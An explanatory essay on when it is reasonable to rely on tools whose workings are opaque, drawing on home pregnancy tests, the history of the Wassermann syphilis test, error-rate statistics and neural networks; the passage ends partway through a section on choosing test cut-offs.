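# Relying on Black-Box Tools: Diagnostic Tests, Error Rates and Opaque AI

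## What a black-box tool is and who does not understand it

A black-box tool is one that someone uses without knowing how it turns inputs into outputs. Patients and doctors act every day on medical tests whose workings they could not explain, and in a few cases doctors relied on a test or drug for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. Philosophers of science have long asked when such reliance is reasonable. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because the makers of the most capable AI systems cannot say in any detail how those systems arrive at a given answer.

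The home pregnancy test is a good first example because its mechanism, the parts and steps that produce its result, is short enough to describe in full. The test detects human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), a hormone that the placenta secretes after an embryo implants in the womb. Lis (2023) describes how the strip works in *From Cereal Grains to Immunochemistry*. The user wets one end with urine, which spreads along a membrane and picks up loose antibodies, proteins that bind one particular substance, here hCG. Each antibody carries a coloured label, which may be a dye or, as in the strip that *Optimization of an Optical Inspection System Based on the Taguchi Method* describes, tiny particles of gold. Any hCG in the urine binds to the labelled antibodies and travels with them to the test line, a stripe of antibodies fixed to the membrane. The fixed antibodies also bind hCG, so they hold the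 hormone and its attached labels in place, and a coloured line appears as the labels build up. If the urine contains no hCG, nothing holds the labels there and the stripe stays blank.

The strip carries more labelled antibody than the hormone can bind. The surplus flows to the control line, where fixed antibodies bind the labelled antibodies themselves, so this line should colour whether or not the user is pregnant. If it stays blank, the test is invalid, whatever the test line shows.

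A typical user probably knows little of this beyond where to put the urine, how long to wait, how to read the lines, and perhaps that the test detects a hormone. A US government page for the public, *Pregnancy tests*, gives two rules for reading the result. Even a faint line most likely means pregnancy, and a blank control line means the test did not work and the user should take another. A person can follow both rules without knowing that the test uses antibodies. Digital versions, on sale since 2003, show the user even less. A sensor inside the stick measures the light that the lines reflect, and a display shows "pregnant" or "not pregnant".

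Early users of home pregnancy tests saw more of the process. According to Lis, the first kits on the American market, in 1976, contained test tubes, droppers, dried sheep blood cells and serum. The procedure had ten steps and took two hours, and the tubes had to stand somewhere free of vibration. These users may not have understood the test any better than later users did, but they could see the materials and the steps. Over the next three decades, manufacturers moved nearly all of this inside the stick.

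In *Pandora's Hope*, the sociologist of science Bruno Latour (1999) uses "blackboxing" for the way scientific and technical work drops out of sight once it succeeds. When a machine runs well, people attend only to what goes in and what comes out. The image comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals, whose practitioners drew a plain box in their diagrams wherever the machinery was too complicated to draw. In *Science in Action*, Latour (1987) gives the example of a computer scientist in Paris in 1985 who displays pictures of DNA on an office computer. In 1951 scientists were competing fiercely over the shape of DNA, and in 1980 that model of computer was a tangle of cables that engineers could not keep running for more than a few seconds. By 1985 the computer scientist can use both without trouble and has no reason to look inside them.

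He could look if he wanted to, though, since the manual and the textbook are on the shelf. Latour's boxes stay shut because people don't need to open them, even though they could. Successful tools tend to become opaque, but opacity isn't evidence of success, because a fraudulent device is just as hard to see into.

### Opacity

Philosophers call this ignorance opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives the standard definition, on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Roughly, these are the parts that bear on whether its result is right. Which parts are relevant varies with the kind of process, and Humphreys leaves open whether the user of an instrument has to know what happens between input and output to know that the reading is correct.

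Opacity therefore depends on the user as well as the tool. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) takes as its main case a rescue robot with object-recognition software, which helps the police to explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Suppose the screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may well conclude that the object is certainly a door. Someone who knows the software's limitations will be more cautious, so the same output can lead one person to a well-founded belief and another to a careless one.

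Whether a tool is a black box also depends on the date. Egyptian papyri from about 1500 to 1300 BCE describe a pregnancy test in which wheat and barley were watered with a woman's urine for about ten days. If the grain sprouted, she was taken to be pregnant. Nobody at the time could have explained why. According to Lis, the reason is probably that pregnant women's urine contains more oestrogen, which can stimulate germination.

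Under Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to anyone who does not know all the relevant facts about it, so a single unknown fact is enough. Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, points out that even the manufacturers of measuring instruments know only up to a point how their products work in detail. They rely largely on rules of thumb and practical experience, and the uncertainty grows when parts from several manufacturers have to work together. Almost every advanced instrument is therefore opaque to everyone, including its makers. If opacity alone made reliance unreasonable, most laboratories could not reasonably rely on their instruments, so any good objection to opaque AI has to be more specific.

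Humphreys also has a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to a person if human nature, or whatever nature that person has, prevents them from ever knowing all its relevant elements. Large computer simulations are essentially opaque to us because they involve so many calculations, done so fast, that no person or group could work through them. The pregnancy test is not essentially opaque to anyone who can follow a page on antibodies.

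Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, go one level further, to what they call fundamental opacity, where no agent of any nature could ever know everything relevant. In their formal version the levels differ only in how far the ignorance extends:

- opaque to X at time t: there is some relevant fact about the process that X does not know at t;
- essentially opaque to X: at every time t, there is some such fact;
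- fundamentally opaque: for every X and every t, there is some such fact.

They distinguish the last two using Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect with human reasoning powers extended almost without limit. Simulations for the ATLAS particle detector at CERN can use about a million lines of code, which a compiler can turn into as many as a hundred million machine instructions. No person will ever read all that, but the demon could, since every step is written down. By this standard, no AI system that runs as a program is fundamentally opaque. Possible examples of fundamental opacity include Bohmian versions of quantum theory, which assign every particle an exact velocity that no experiment could discover.

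*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. One kind of ignorance does seem to fit it badly. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), calls climate models opaque because the people who build and use them do not always understand which features account for their successes and failures. Someone could in principle check every line of such a model and still not understand this, so counting the steps one has not inspected would miss this kind of ignorance.

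### Four kinds of ignorance

The makers of a pregnancy test know how it works. The user does not, but only for lack of training, and a biochemist could explain it in ten minutes. Secrecy can also make a tool a black box. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend, which outsiders cannot inspect because it is proprietary. In both cases somebody understands the tool, and whoever relies on it also relies indirectly on the people who understand it. Those people may be hard to identify. The rescue robot that Schmidt and Blatt discuss contains components from an unknown number of developers, easily hundreds, and the police officer operating it cannot tell how carefully each of them worked.

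A whole profession can also believe it knows how a tool works and be wrong. Doctors adopted the Wassermann test for syphilis in 1906 and used it for decades with a mistaken theory of what it detected.

In other cases, experts understand only part of how a tool works. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for about 75 years, but *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) lists at least a dozen candidate mechanisms and gives no complete account.

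The makers of a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, know exactly how they built it but not what rule it has learned. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the result on, usually after some simple operation such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Boge and Grünke use the tiny example of a network that has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Two units in the middle are enough. One adds the inputs, the other adds them and subtracts 1 (with zero in place of any negative result), and the output is the first result minus twice the second. Inputs of 1 and 0 then give 1 − 0 = 1, and inputs of 1 and 1 give 2 − 2 = 0. In practice nobody picks such weights by hand. The makers start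 with arbitrary ones, run the network on examples for which they have the right answers, and compute a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss. In symbols, if θ stands for all the weights, g for the slope of the loss and ε for a small step size, each round of training replaces θ with θ − εg. The network's "learning" consists only of this repeated adjustment, and after many rounds its outputs are mostly right.

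Anyone can read off the rule that a network with two middle units follows. Large networks have up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Their makers chose the training data, wrote the training procedure and can print out every weight, but they cannot tell from the printout which features of the input the network uses or why it succeeds. Size is only part of the problem. Boge notes that even in fairly small networks that a person could inspect, it is not at first clear what the individual units contribute.

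Boge expresses the additional ignorance as the question of what the AI actually learns, which researchers could partly answer in one case from physics. He describes work by Chang and colleagues, whose network sorted particle-collision data by whether they came from new or known particles. The network failed when they statistically erased the masses of certain short-lived intermediate particles from the data. It had evidently been extracting those masses, although nobody had programmed it to. The physicists knew which quantity to erase because they rely on it themselves. It is much less obvious what to erase if a network relies on something no human has thought of.

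Such cases are realistic, because people use deep networks partly to avoid having to specify the relevant features. Boge and Grünke report a comparison of networks trained on 2.6 million simulated collisions to pick out signs of a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson. Deep networks that received only more or less raw detector quantities did better than shallow ones that also received quantities physicists had worked out by hand. However, the physicists lost some insight into why the deep networks' method worked.

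### Sensitivity, specificity and what a positive result is worth

All these users can know how often their tool is wrong, provided that somebody has compared its results with the truth. For a medical test, this comparison gives two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the target condition (the disease or state the test is meant to detect) who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative. Nobody needs to know how a test works to calculate either figure. Lis recounts that in 1963 Ghalioungui and colleagues repeated the Egyptian grain test. Of the 40 urine samples from pregnant women, 70% stimulated germination, and none of the samples from men or non-pregnant women did. In that small trial, the grain test therefore had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 100%, and calculating these figures required no knowledge of oestrogen.

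Someone with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on the prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the condition. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 people and a test with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 1% |
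|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 5,000 | 100 |
| of whom test positive (correct) | 4,950 | 99 |
| of whom test negative (wrong) | 50 | 1 |
| People without the condition | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| of whom test positive (wrong) | 250 | 495 |
| of whom test negative (correct) | 4,750 | 9,405 |
| All positive results | 5,200 | 594 |
| Positive predictive value | about 95% | about 17% |

The test is the same in both columns. When the condition is rare, almost everyone tested is healthy, so a few false positives per hundred healthy people add up to far more than the 99 correct positives. The positive predictive value is sensitivity × prevalence, divided by the sum of that product and (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence), with all quantities as fractions. Negative results are more reliable when the condition is rarer. At 1% prevalence, 9,405 of 9,406 are correct.

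A single percentage for "accuracy" does not show any of this. At 1% prevalence, the test in the table gives the right result for about 95% of people, while a device that always printed "negative" would be right for 99% but detect no cases. Lis gives the accuracy of the 1976 home kits as 97% for a positive result and 80% for a negative one. These appear to be predictive values. If so, they depend partly on who buys the kits, because people who buy a pregnancy test usually have some reason to suspect a pregnancy, which makes the prevalence among them high. An error rate is useful to a user only if it is given for a stated purpose and population, with false positives and false negatives counted separately.

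Knowing how often a positive result is right also isn't enough to decide what to do. A positive result that is right 17% of the time is a good reason for a second test but a very bad reason for an operation.

### From diagnostic tests to opaque AI

If people may rely on a strip of antibodies that they do not understand because somebody has counted its mistakes, it seems that they may rely on a neural network on the same terms. Doboszewski and Elder come close to saying so. They observe that trust in a method does not require an understanding of how it works, a familiar point about scientific instruments such as microscopes, and they think one can judge opaque computer methods likewise by their performance. Made fully general, the argument has four premises:

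1. It is reasonable to act on a diagnostic test whose mechanism one does not know.
2. Its measured error rate is what makes this reasonable.
3. The error rate of an opaque AI system can be measured in the same way.
4. No other difference between the two matters.

So it is reasonable to act on opaque AI.

Few people will deny premise 1, at least where the action is in proportion to the result. Premise 2 is easier to doubt than it looks. The pregnancy test has a measured error rate, but its makers also understand it, and perhaps the user's trust is reasonable because somebody competent knows why the strip works. Since the test has both, it cannot show which of them makes the trust reasonable. To find out, we need cases in which people had a record of results but nobody had a correct account of the mechanism, such as the Wassermann test and lithium.

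Premise 3 concerns measurement. To count a test's mistakes, investigators need a settled question, a population like the one that will use the test, and a more reliable way to find out the truth. For a pregnancy test, that may just mean waiting a few months. A program that sorts photographs of skin into melanoma and harmless moles can also meet these conditions. But people use general-purpose AI, such as a large language model, for tasks nobody fixed in advance, so it is not clear which question and which population a single error rate would refer to.

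Premise 4 claims that there is no relevant difference, so a single one would refute it. Doboszewski and Elder do not accept so strong a claim. In black hole imaging, they would trust machine learning only where other methods can independently check the results. Schmidt and Blatt allow that a good record can sometimes replace an explanation, but they suspect that many sensitive uses may require one. The tools themselves also differ. A pregnancy strip has one use and works the same way whether or not anyone is checking it. We cannot assume either of these things about a large language model.

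## The Wassermann test for syphilis, used for decades on a mistaken theory

From 1906 until the 1940s, doctors diagnosed syphilis with the Wassermann test, a blood test that nobody could correctly explain. They had a long record of its results, so the test is a better guide than the pregnancy test to how far a record alone can justify trusting a tool.

Syphilis is a bacterial infection that people usually catch through sex. In the primary stage it causes a painless sore, the chancre, which heals without treatment. A rash usually follows in the secondary stage. The infection can then stay latent, without symptoms, for years or for life, but in some untreated people it reaches the tertiary stage and damages the heart, the nervous system or other organs. Because a latent infection has no visible signs, doctors had a strong reason to want a blood test. Fritz Schaudinn and Erich Hoffmann identified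 the bacterium, *Treponema pallidum*, in 1905. August von Wassermann, Albert Neisser and Carl Bruck published their test a year later.

### How the test worked

Immunologists of the time treated it as a law that an antibody binds only to its antigen, the substance that provoked it. Wassermann's team relied on this principle, which implied that people with syphilis should have antibodies that bind only to the bacterium. To find these antibodies, the team needed bacterial material, but nobody could grow the organism in a laboratory. *Serological Tests for Syphilis* (Cayton, 1966) describes how they used an extract from the liver of a stillborn child with syphilis, because such livers are full of the bacteria.

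Nobody can see antibodies binding in a test tube. The team made the binding visible through complement, a group of proteins in fresh blood that bursts cells once antibodies have attached to them. When antibodies bind to their antigen, they use up, or "fix", complement. The test had four steps:

1. Take the patient's serum, the liquid left after blood has clotted, and heat it to 56°C. This destroys the patient's own complement but leaves the antibodies intact.
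2. Add the liver extract and a measured amount of fresh guinea pig serum, which supplies new complement. If the patient's antibodies bind to something in the extract, they use this complement up.
3. Add sheep's red blood cells that already have antibodies attached to them. These cells burst if any complement is left.
4. Look at the tube. If the cells have burst and coloured the liquid red, there was complement left and the result is negative. If the cells are whole, something used up the complement and the result is positive.

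A positive result therefore showed that something in the serum had reacted with something in the extract, without identifying either substance.

The first published results included trials that looked for bacterial material rather than antibodies, in which 64 of 69 extracts from syphilitic patients reacted and none of 14 extracts from other people did. Wassermann concluded that syphilitic antigen was reacting with syphilitic antibodies. Most doctors who used the test had to take this conclusion on trust. *Notes on Clinical Methods* (1908), an explanation for practitioners, gave up on defining every new term. *The Wassermann Reaction* (1909) predicted that the ordinary physician would have to hand the case over to "the laboratory man" until somebody found a simpler method.

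### What the test detected

Evidence against the theory appeared within about a year. In 1907 Levaditi and Marie found that liver extracts from stillborn infants without syphilis also worked, so the test did not need the bacterium. That same year, Karl Landsteiner and colleagues suggested that the active ingredient might be a fat rather than a protein, according to Lackner and Müller-Calleja (2016), in *Antiphospholipid Antibodies*. Yet Löwy (1993), in *Testing for a sexually transmissible disease, 1907–1970*, recounts that Wassermann's collaborator Julius Citron was still teaching in 1910 that every true antibody is specific. The Wassermann test did not fit that rule, because it worked with extracts from uninfected tissue.

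Serologists, the specialists who test blood serum, kept the test but changed the extract used in it, choosing the new one purely by its results. Browning and Kennaway explained in *The Use of "Antigens" in Diagnosis by the Wassermann Reaction* (1919) that they wanted the extract that produced the largest difference between positive and negative sera, because they had no other index of a positive result. Alcoholic extracts of heart muscle did this outstandingly well, so laboratories used human heart.

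The French physician Georges Thibierge wrote in *Apparent Deviations of the Wassermann Reaction* (1918) that the test used unknown substances, in unknown doses, to look for "substances of unknown composition existing in unknown doses." He thought doctors should keep using the test but stop treating it as error-proof, and in particular stop deciding on injections of salvarsan, an arsenic drug, from its result alone.

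A decade later the explanation had changed but was no better. After a 1928 conference on these tests, Vedder wrote in *The Application of the Serological Tests for Syphilis* that the mechanism was "not entirely known" and that the test did not detect antibodies. He thought it more likely that syphilis changed the electrical charge on certain blood proteins, making them clump with the fatty particles in the extract.

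Vedder concluded from this that a patient who stayed positive after treatment must still be infected, because antibodies can outlast an infection but a by-product of the bacteria should disappear when the bacteria do. He cited a study of 900 syphilis patients at Johns Hopkins, 118 of whom were still positive after a year of regular treatment. The investigator could prove active disease in only 56 of the 118, but Vedder's theory implied that the other 62 were infected too. Counting how often the test detected syphilis in untreated people could not have corrected him, because he was using the test to decide whether treated patients were still infected.

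In 1942 Mary Pangborn isolated the active substance from beef heart, a fat called cardiolipin. It is found in the membranes of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Extracts of healthy tissue had worked in the test because healthy cells contain cardiolipin. The substances in patients' serum were antibodies after all, but they reacted to fats that people and bacteria share. Laboratories could now replace crude extracts with a mixture of purified cardiolipin and two other fats, lecithin and cholesterol, and their results became easier to reproduce.

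Wassermann was right that syphilis provokes the antibodies, but he wrongly thought that only the bacterium could supply the antigen and that only syphilis could provoke the antibodies. Papp, Park and colleagues (2024), in *CDC Laboratory Recommendations for Syphilis Testing, United States, 2024*, note that *Treponema pallidum* itself contains cardiolipin, which researchers first reported in 1979. Rabbits with an active infection make more antibodies to cardiolipin than rabbits injected with inactivated bacteria, so the antibodies are probably a response to fats from both the bacteria and the animal's own damaged cells.

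### How serologists measured its reliability

Serologists could count the test's errors without knowing about cardiolipin, but the early counts varied widely. *Gottheil* (1912), a summary of one specialist's review, puts the chance that a positive result meant syphilis at 99% if the serologist was good. In *Value of Wassermann Test* (1914), Nicolas and Gaté reported from Lyon that 30% of 63 people without syphilis had tested positive.

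One problem was that the Wassermann test varied from one laboratory to another. *Reliability of Wassermann Test* (1915) reports the results of O. D. Phelps, who sent samples of the same blood to several laboratories at once. Four laboratories agreed on 60% of 113 samples, three agreed on 52% of another 135, and two agreed on 65% of another 110. Because even two laboratories disagreed on about a third of the samples, the test had no single error rate.

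The Danish serologist Harald Boas tried to remove guesswork from the Wassermann test. According to *The Wassermann Reaction* (1911), a summary of Paul Fildes's review of his work, Boas kept every ingredient constant except the patient's serum and measured the colour of the liquid instead of judging it by eye. He also ran 1,064 investigations on many other diseases. He could then set a threshold without knowing what was reacting, by counting a serum as positive only if its reaction exceeded that of every non-syphilitic serum by a margin for technical error.

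The League of Nations took up the problem in the 1920s, as Otto (1924) describes in *Internationale Serumkonferenz in Kopenhagen*. A subcommittee, with Wassermann as one of its chairmen, asked several institutes to compare his test with the newer flocculation tests, in which antibodies and extract clump into visible flakes and no red blood cells are needed. Each institute tested its own sera, and their conclusions differed, apparently because of details of technique. Thorvald Madsen, who ran the Danish state serum institute, therefore invited the investigators to Copenhagen in late 1923 to test the same sera side by side.

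After two weeks, the conference concluded that the Wassermann test gave the most positive results in definite cases of syphilis. Possible false positives were rare, and some investigators had none. The flocculation tests could not yet replace it, but they detected a few cases that it missed. The conference therefore recommended using both, and insisted that only experienced people in properly equipped laboratories should perform any of these tests.

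In 1928, 37 representatives from 19 countries met at a second Copenhagen conference. According to Vedder, they resolved that a negative result does not exclude syphilis, and that doctors should never accept an unexpected positive until a second specimen has confirmed it. If several different methods all gave a positive result, they considered syphilis close to certain except in a few well-defined conditions. Uruguay's Institute for the Prevention of Syphilis convened a third conference at Montevideo in September 1930, whose proceedings form the League of Nations' *Report of the Laboratory Conference on the Serodiagnosis of Syphilis* (1931). A Hong Kong official wrote in the colony's *Annual Report 1932* (1932) that the Kahn test, an American flocculation test, had clearly outperformed the best Wassermann techniques at the last two conferences. The Kahn test was also cheaper and had fewer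 ingredients that could go wrong.

The United States ran its own comparison after the American Society of Clinical Pathologists asked the Public Health Service to sponsor one. Two syphilis specialists, two clinical pathologists and one of the Service's own officers organised it. Cumming, Hazen and colleagues (1935), in *The Evaluation of Serodiagnostic Tests for Syphilis in the United States*, report that the study used 1,200 specimens of blood and spinal fluid and tried to reproduce the conditions of ordinary practice. They judged the results a great credit to the serologists who took part.

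These trials show that people can compare and improve tests without understanding them, but the trials were weaker evidence than the serologists thought. Vedder says that the Wassermann and Kahn tests agreed in at least 95% of cases, and takes this as a sign that both were exceptionally reliable. However, both used extracts of heart muscle and detected antibodies to the same fats. If a patient had those antibodies for some reason other than syphilis, both tests would tend to give a false positive. Vedder notes that the two mechanisms were essentially the same, but doesn't conclude that the tests could make the same errors.

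Work on syphilis also produced the terms sensitivity and specificity, which doctors now use for every diagnostic test. *On the Origin of Sensitivity and Specificity* (Binney, Hyde and Bossuyt, 2021) traces both ideas to the serology of the early 1900s, particularly complement fixation tests for syphilis, though textbooks often credit them to Jacob Yerushalmy in 1947. The words first described chemistry, where a specific antibody bound to a single antigen. Serologists gradually came to use them for diagnosis instead, where a specific test stayed negative in people without the disease. Kahn's book *Serology in syphilis control* (1942), published five years before Yerushalmy's paper, has "principles of sensitivity and specificity" in its subtitle.

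Chemical and diagnostic specificity are easy to confuse, and Wassermann's contemporaries had reason to do so. If the antibodies bound only to the syphilis bacterium, then only people who had been exposed to it should test positive. The results with healthy liver extracts undermined this reasoning by showing that the test was not chemically specific. It could still be diagnostically specific, but the only way to find out was to count how often people without syphilis tested positive.

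### False positives among healthy people

Serologists had known since about 1910 that people with no history or sign of syphilis occasionally tested positive. Cayton, who directed the public health laboratory in Bristol, says this was not a problem at the time because doctors tested only people already likely to have syphilis.

Over the following decades, hospitals began testing pregnant women, blood banks tested donors, and most US states came to require a test before marriage. Syphilis is rare in these groups, so a positive result was much less reliable than in a syphilis clinic, where the test had worked well. In Cayton's example, where three people in 1,003 have syphilis, a test with 99% specificity gives ten false positives alongside three correct ones. Even at 99.9% specificity, one positive in four is false. A healthy woman could be wrongly led to think, during pregnancy or just before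 her wedding, that she had a venereal disease.

For a long time nobody could count these mistakes properly, because doctors could not tell by examination whether a person who felt well but tested positive had latent syphilis or a false result. Vedder was inclined to trust the test. He wrote that repeated positives in someone who seemed healthy could be evidence of "the inadequacy of methods of clinical examination".

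In 1949, Nelson and Mayer reported a test that made it possible to check Wassermann results. It used live *Treponema pallidum* from infected rabbits. Serum from a person with syphilis stops the bacteria moving. The test was difficult and expensive, but it responded to the organism rather than to a fat found in every cell. According to Löwy's *Scientific facts and their public* (1995), tests of this kind, together with population data that did not fit the Wassermann results, led doctors in the 1950s to reclassify a high percentage of Wassermann-positive people as "biological false positives".

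Older and modern estimates of the false-positive rate differ widely. *An evaluation of Richardson's verification test in the serodiagnosis of syphilis* quotes a 1941 estimate of one false positive in about 4,000 healthy people. Papp and colleagues give a figure of 0.2% to 0.8% of the population, or one in 500 to one in 125. The modern figure includes people with other illnesses, but part of the gap probably reflects false positives that earlier doctors had counted as latent syphilis.

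Acute infections and recent vaccinations produced false positives that disappeared within months. Other false positives lasted for years, and Cayton noted that many people who had them later developed lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. In the 1980s researchers found that lupus patients with antibodies to cardiolipin and similar fats were more likely to have blood clots and repeated miscarriages. They named the condition antiphospholipid syndrome, after phospholipids, the family of fats that includes cardiolipin. Lackner and Müller-Calleja say that most experts now think the antibodies cause the clots and miscarriages, though how is still disputed. The antibodies that syphilis provokes do not have this effect.

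So for some patients a "false positive" was a true sign of another serious disease, though anyone counting the test's errors would have recorded it only as a mistake. Once doctors knew which antibodies the test detected, they could ask what those antibodies were doing in people without syphilis.

### The tests still in use

Laboratories no longer perform the original test, but they still look for the same antibodies, mainly with the VDRL (Venereal Disease Research Laboratory) and RPR (rapid plasma reagin) tests. Both are flocculation tests that use purified cardiolipin, lecithin and cholesterol. The sensitivities in the table come from the reviews by Papp and colleagues and by Tuddenham, Katz and Ghanem (2020), in *Syphilis Laboratory Guidelines*.

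| Stage of syphilis | Sensitivity of VDRL | Sensitivity of RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 50–78% | 49–76%, with 93% in one study |
| Secondary | 100% | 91–100% |
| Early latent | 82–100% | no separate figure |
| Late latent | 64–75% | 61% |
| Tertiary | 47–64% | no separate figure |

The figures for primary syphilis come from studies that confirmed the disease by finding the bacteria under a microscope. The figures for latent and tertiary syphilis are much less certain. Some studies had fewer than 20 patients, and Tuddenham and colleagues criticize the poorly defined standards for deciding who had the disease. TheNNT's *Operating Characteristics of Diagnostic Tests for Syphilis* adds that most studies mainly enrolled people whose blood had already tested positive, which pushes the apparent sensitivity towards 100%. In one study of 31 patients with secondary syphilis, a positive VDRL was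 part of the definition of a case, so the closely related RPR unsurprisingly detected all of them.

Nicolas and Gaté had found a similar pattern in 1914, with 60% of patients positive at the chancre stage and 90% in the secondary stage. They had only 40 patients, but doctors seem to have known roughly when to distrust a negative result long before anybody knew why antibody levels rise and fall.

Laboratories now pair these tests with others that detect antibodies specific to the bacterium. Papp and colleagues warn that a single positive result from either kind of test can be misleading. The specific antibodies usually persist for life, even after a cure, so they cannot show whether treatment has worked. Antibodies to the fats usually decline after treatment, so the less specific test is more useful for monitoring patients. In some people, though, these antibodies never disappear despite the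 recommended treatment, so Vedder was wrong to treat a persistent positive as a simple sign of active infection.

### Measurement and shared belief

One natural reading of this history is that measurement alone made the test useful. Serologists chose heart extract because it separated the sera best, Boas set his threshold from 1,064 investigations, and the conferences ranked the tests by their results. None of these steps required a correct theory, and by 1923 they had produced a test good enough to use on patients with suspected syphilis.

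The Polish bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck used the Wassermann test as the main example in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935), an early classic of the sociology of science. He asked how serologists with false assumptions and unreliable early experiments had ended up with a usable test. He answered that they shared a "thought style", a common stock of beliefs and habits that shaped what they looked for and which results they took seriously. They were convinced that each disease had its own cause and its own antibodies, so they blamed bad results on technique and kept adjusting the test. Löwy similarly says that serologists collectively turned a "relatively inefficient" test into an "incontestable scientific fact", helped by this belief in specific antibodies and by health officials who badly wanted a test for syphilis. By 1930, according to the magazine Mètode, there were some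 10,000 scientific works on the test.

Historians have since corrected Fleck on details. In *The Collective Construction of a Scientific Fact*, van den Belt (2011) argues that Fleck misread the switch from looking for bacterial material to looking for antibodies, but keeps his broader picture of a zigzag path from false assumptions to a test that worked.

Fleck and Löwy explain convincingly why people persisted with the test. A purely practical person who saw Phelps's figures in 1915 might well have given up on it, and continuing took faith in the theory, or at least in the general idea behind it. But faith does not explain why doctors were right to rely on the result. Researchers with equally firm beliefs have spent years improving tests that never worked, whereas the Wassermann test performed well when several laboratories tested the same sera.

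The shared belief also did harm by affecting the counts used to judge the test. Fleck pointed out that doctors used the Wassermann test to help decide which late illnesses were syphilis. They needed to know who had syphilis to measure the test's accuracy, but they were partly using the test to find out. This hardly mattered for patients with a chancre, because doctors could settle the diagnosis with a microscope. When people who seemed healthy tested positive, doctors could mistake a false positive for a newly discovered case of syphilis.

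The Wassermann test therefore supports the claim that a measured error rate can justify relying on a test without a correct theory, but only for patients whose results could be checked. Screening extended the test to people whose results could not be, and the remedy was a better way of checking rather than the discovery of cardiolipin. Knowing about cardiolipin earlier might still have helped, because serologists who knew that their test detected antibodies to a fat in every human cell would have had good reason to doubt a positive result in a healthy bride.

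## How error rates are measured without knowing the mechanism

The serologists who met in Copenhagen in 1923 compared syphilis tests by running them on the same blood. Medical researchers now use a standard method, the diagnostic accuracy study, which compares a test's results with those of a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the target condition. Since 2003 they have had a checklist, STARD, of what such a study should report. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) revised it. The revised checklist has 30 items, and *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* identifies some of them as specific to accuracy studies. These cover the test's intended use, the reference standard, the cut-off for a positive result, whether the people reading the results were blinded, missing results, and the uncertainty of the final figures. An investigator could report all of these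 without knowing how the test works.

### The steps of an accuracy study

Suppose a company has developed a swab test for strep throat, a bacterial infection treatable with antibiotics. (The test and its numbers are invented.) The investigators first define the test's intended use, which covers who will use it, on whom, and for what decision. Here, family doctors will use it on patients with a sore throat to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. A school nurse who wanted to screen children who feel well would need a separate study.

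Next they choose a reference standard. For strep throat they might use a laboratory culture, which takes a day or two to grow the bacteria. The standard has to measure what the test's users need to know, and even an excellent laboratory method can fail to do that. Rapid COVID-19 tests detect viral proteins called antigens, and most studies compare them with PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material. *Methodological problems of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care tests when used in mass testing* points out that PCR can stay positive for weeks after an infection. There is no reference standard for contagiousness. If someone has recovered but is still PCR-positive, a negative antigen test is wrong about whether the virus is present but may be right about whether the person can infect others. The strep swab example assumes for now that the culture is always right.

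The investigators then recruit the kind of people doctors would test in practice. The safest way is to take every patient who comes to the participating practices with a sore throat until they have enough, say 500. Each patient has both the swab and the culture. Whoever reads the swab must not know the culture result, because someone who knows that bacteria grew is more likely to read a doubtful line as a real one. The laboratory staff must not know the swab result either.

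Now they can count the four possible outcomes.

| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| Swab positive | 80 | 8 |
| Swab negative | 20 | 392 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

The sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and the specificity is 392 out of 400, or 98%. Another 500 patients would probably give slightly different figures, so the investigators also report a 95% confidence interval for each. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The simplest formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of people it comes from. This gives 0.80 ± 0.08, or 72% to 88%, for the sensitivity and about 97% to 99% for the specificity. If only 25 patients had been infected and 20 of them had tested positive, the sensitivity would still be 80%, but its interval would run from 64% to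 96%. When a condition is rare, investigators may need to test thousands of people to find enough who have it.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled. If the investigators recruited the wrong kind of patient, a bigger study would give a narrower interval around an inaccurate error rate. Readers can notice this only if the investigators report how they recruited patients, and many do not give the full details. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound and found that they reported, on average, about 20 of the 30 items in the guidelines.

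### Choosing a cut-off

Most tests do not produce a plain yes or no. Suppose an electronic reader measures how dark the line on the swab test is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone must decide how dark a line counts as positive. The table shows how three possible cut-offs would classify the same 500 patients.

| Positive if darkness is at least | Infected patients who test positive | Uninfected patients who test positive | Sensitivity | Specificity |
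|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95 of 100 | 60 of 400 | 95% | 85% |
| 40 | 80 of 100 | 8 of 400 | 80% | 98% |
| 60 | 60 of 100 | 2 of 400 | 60% | 99.5% |

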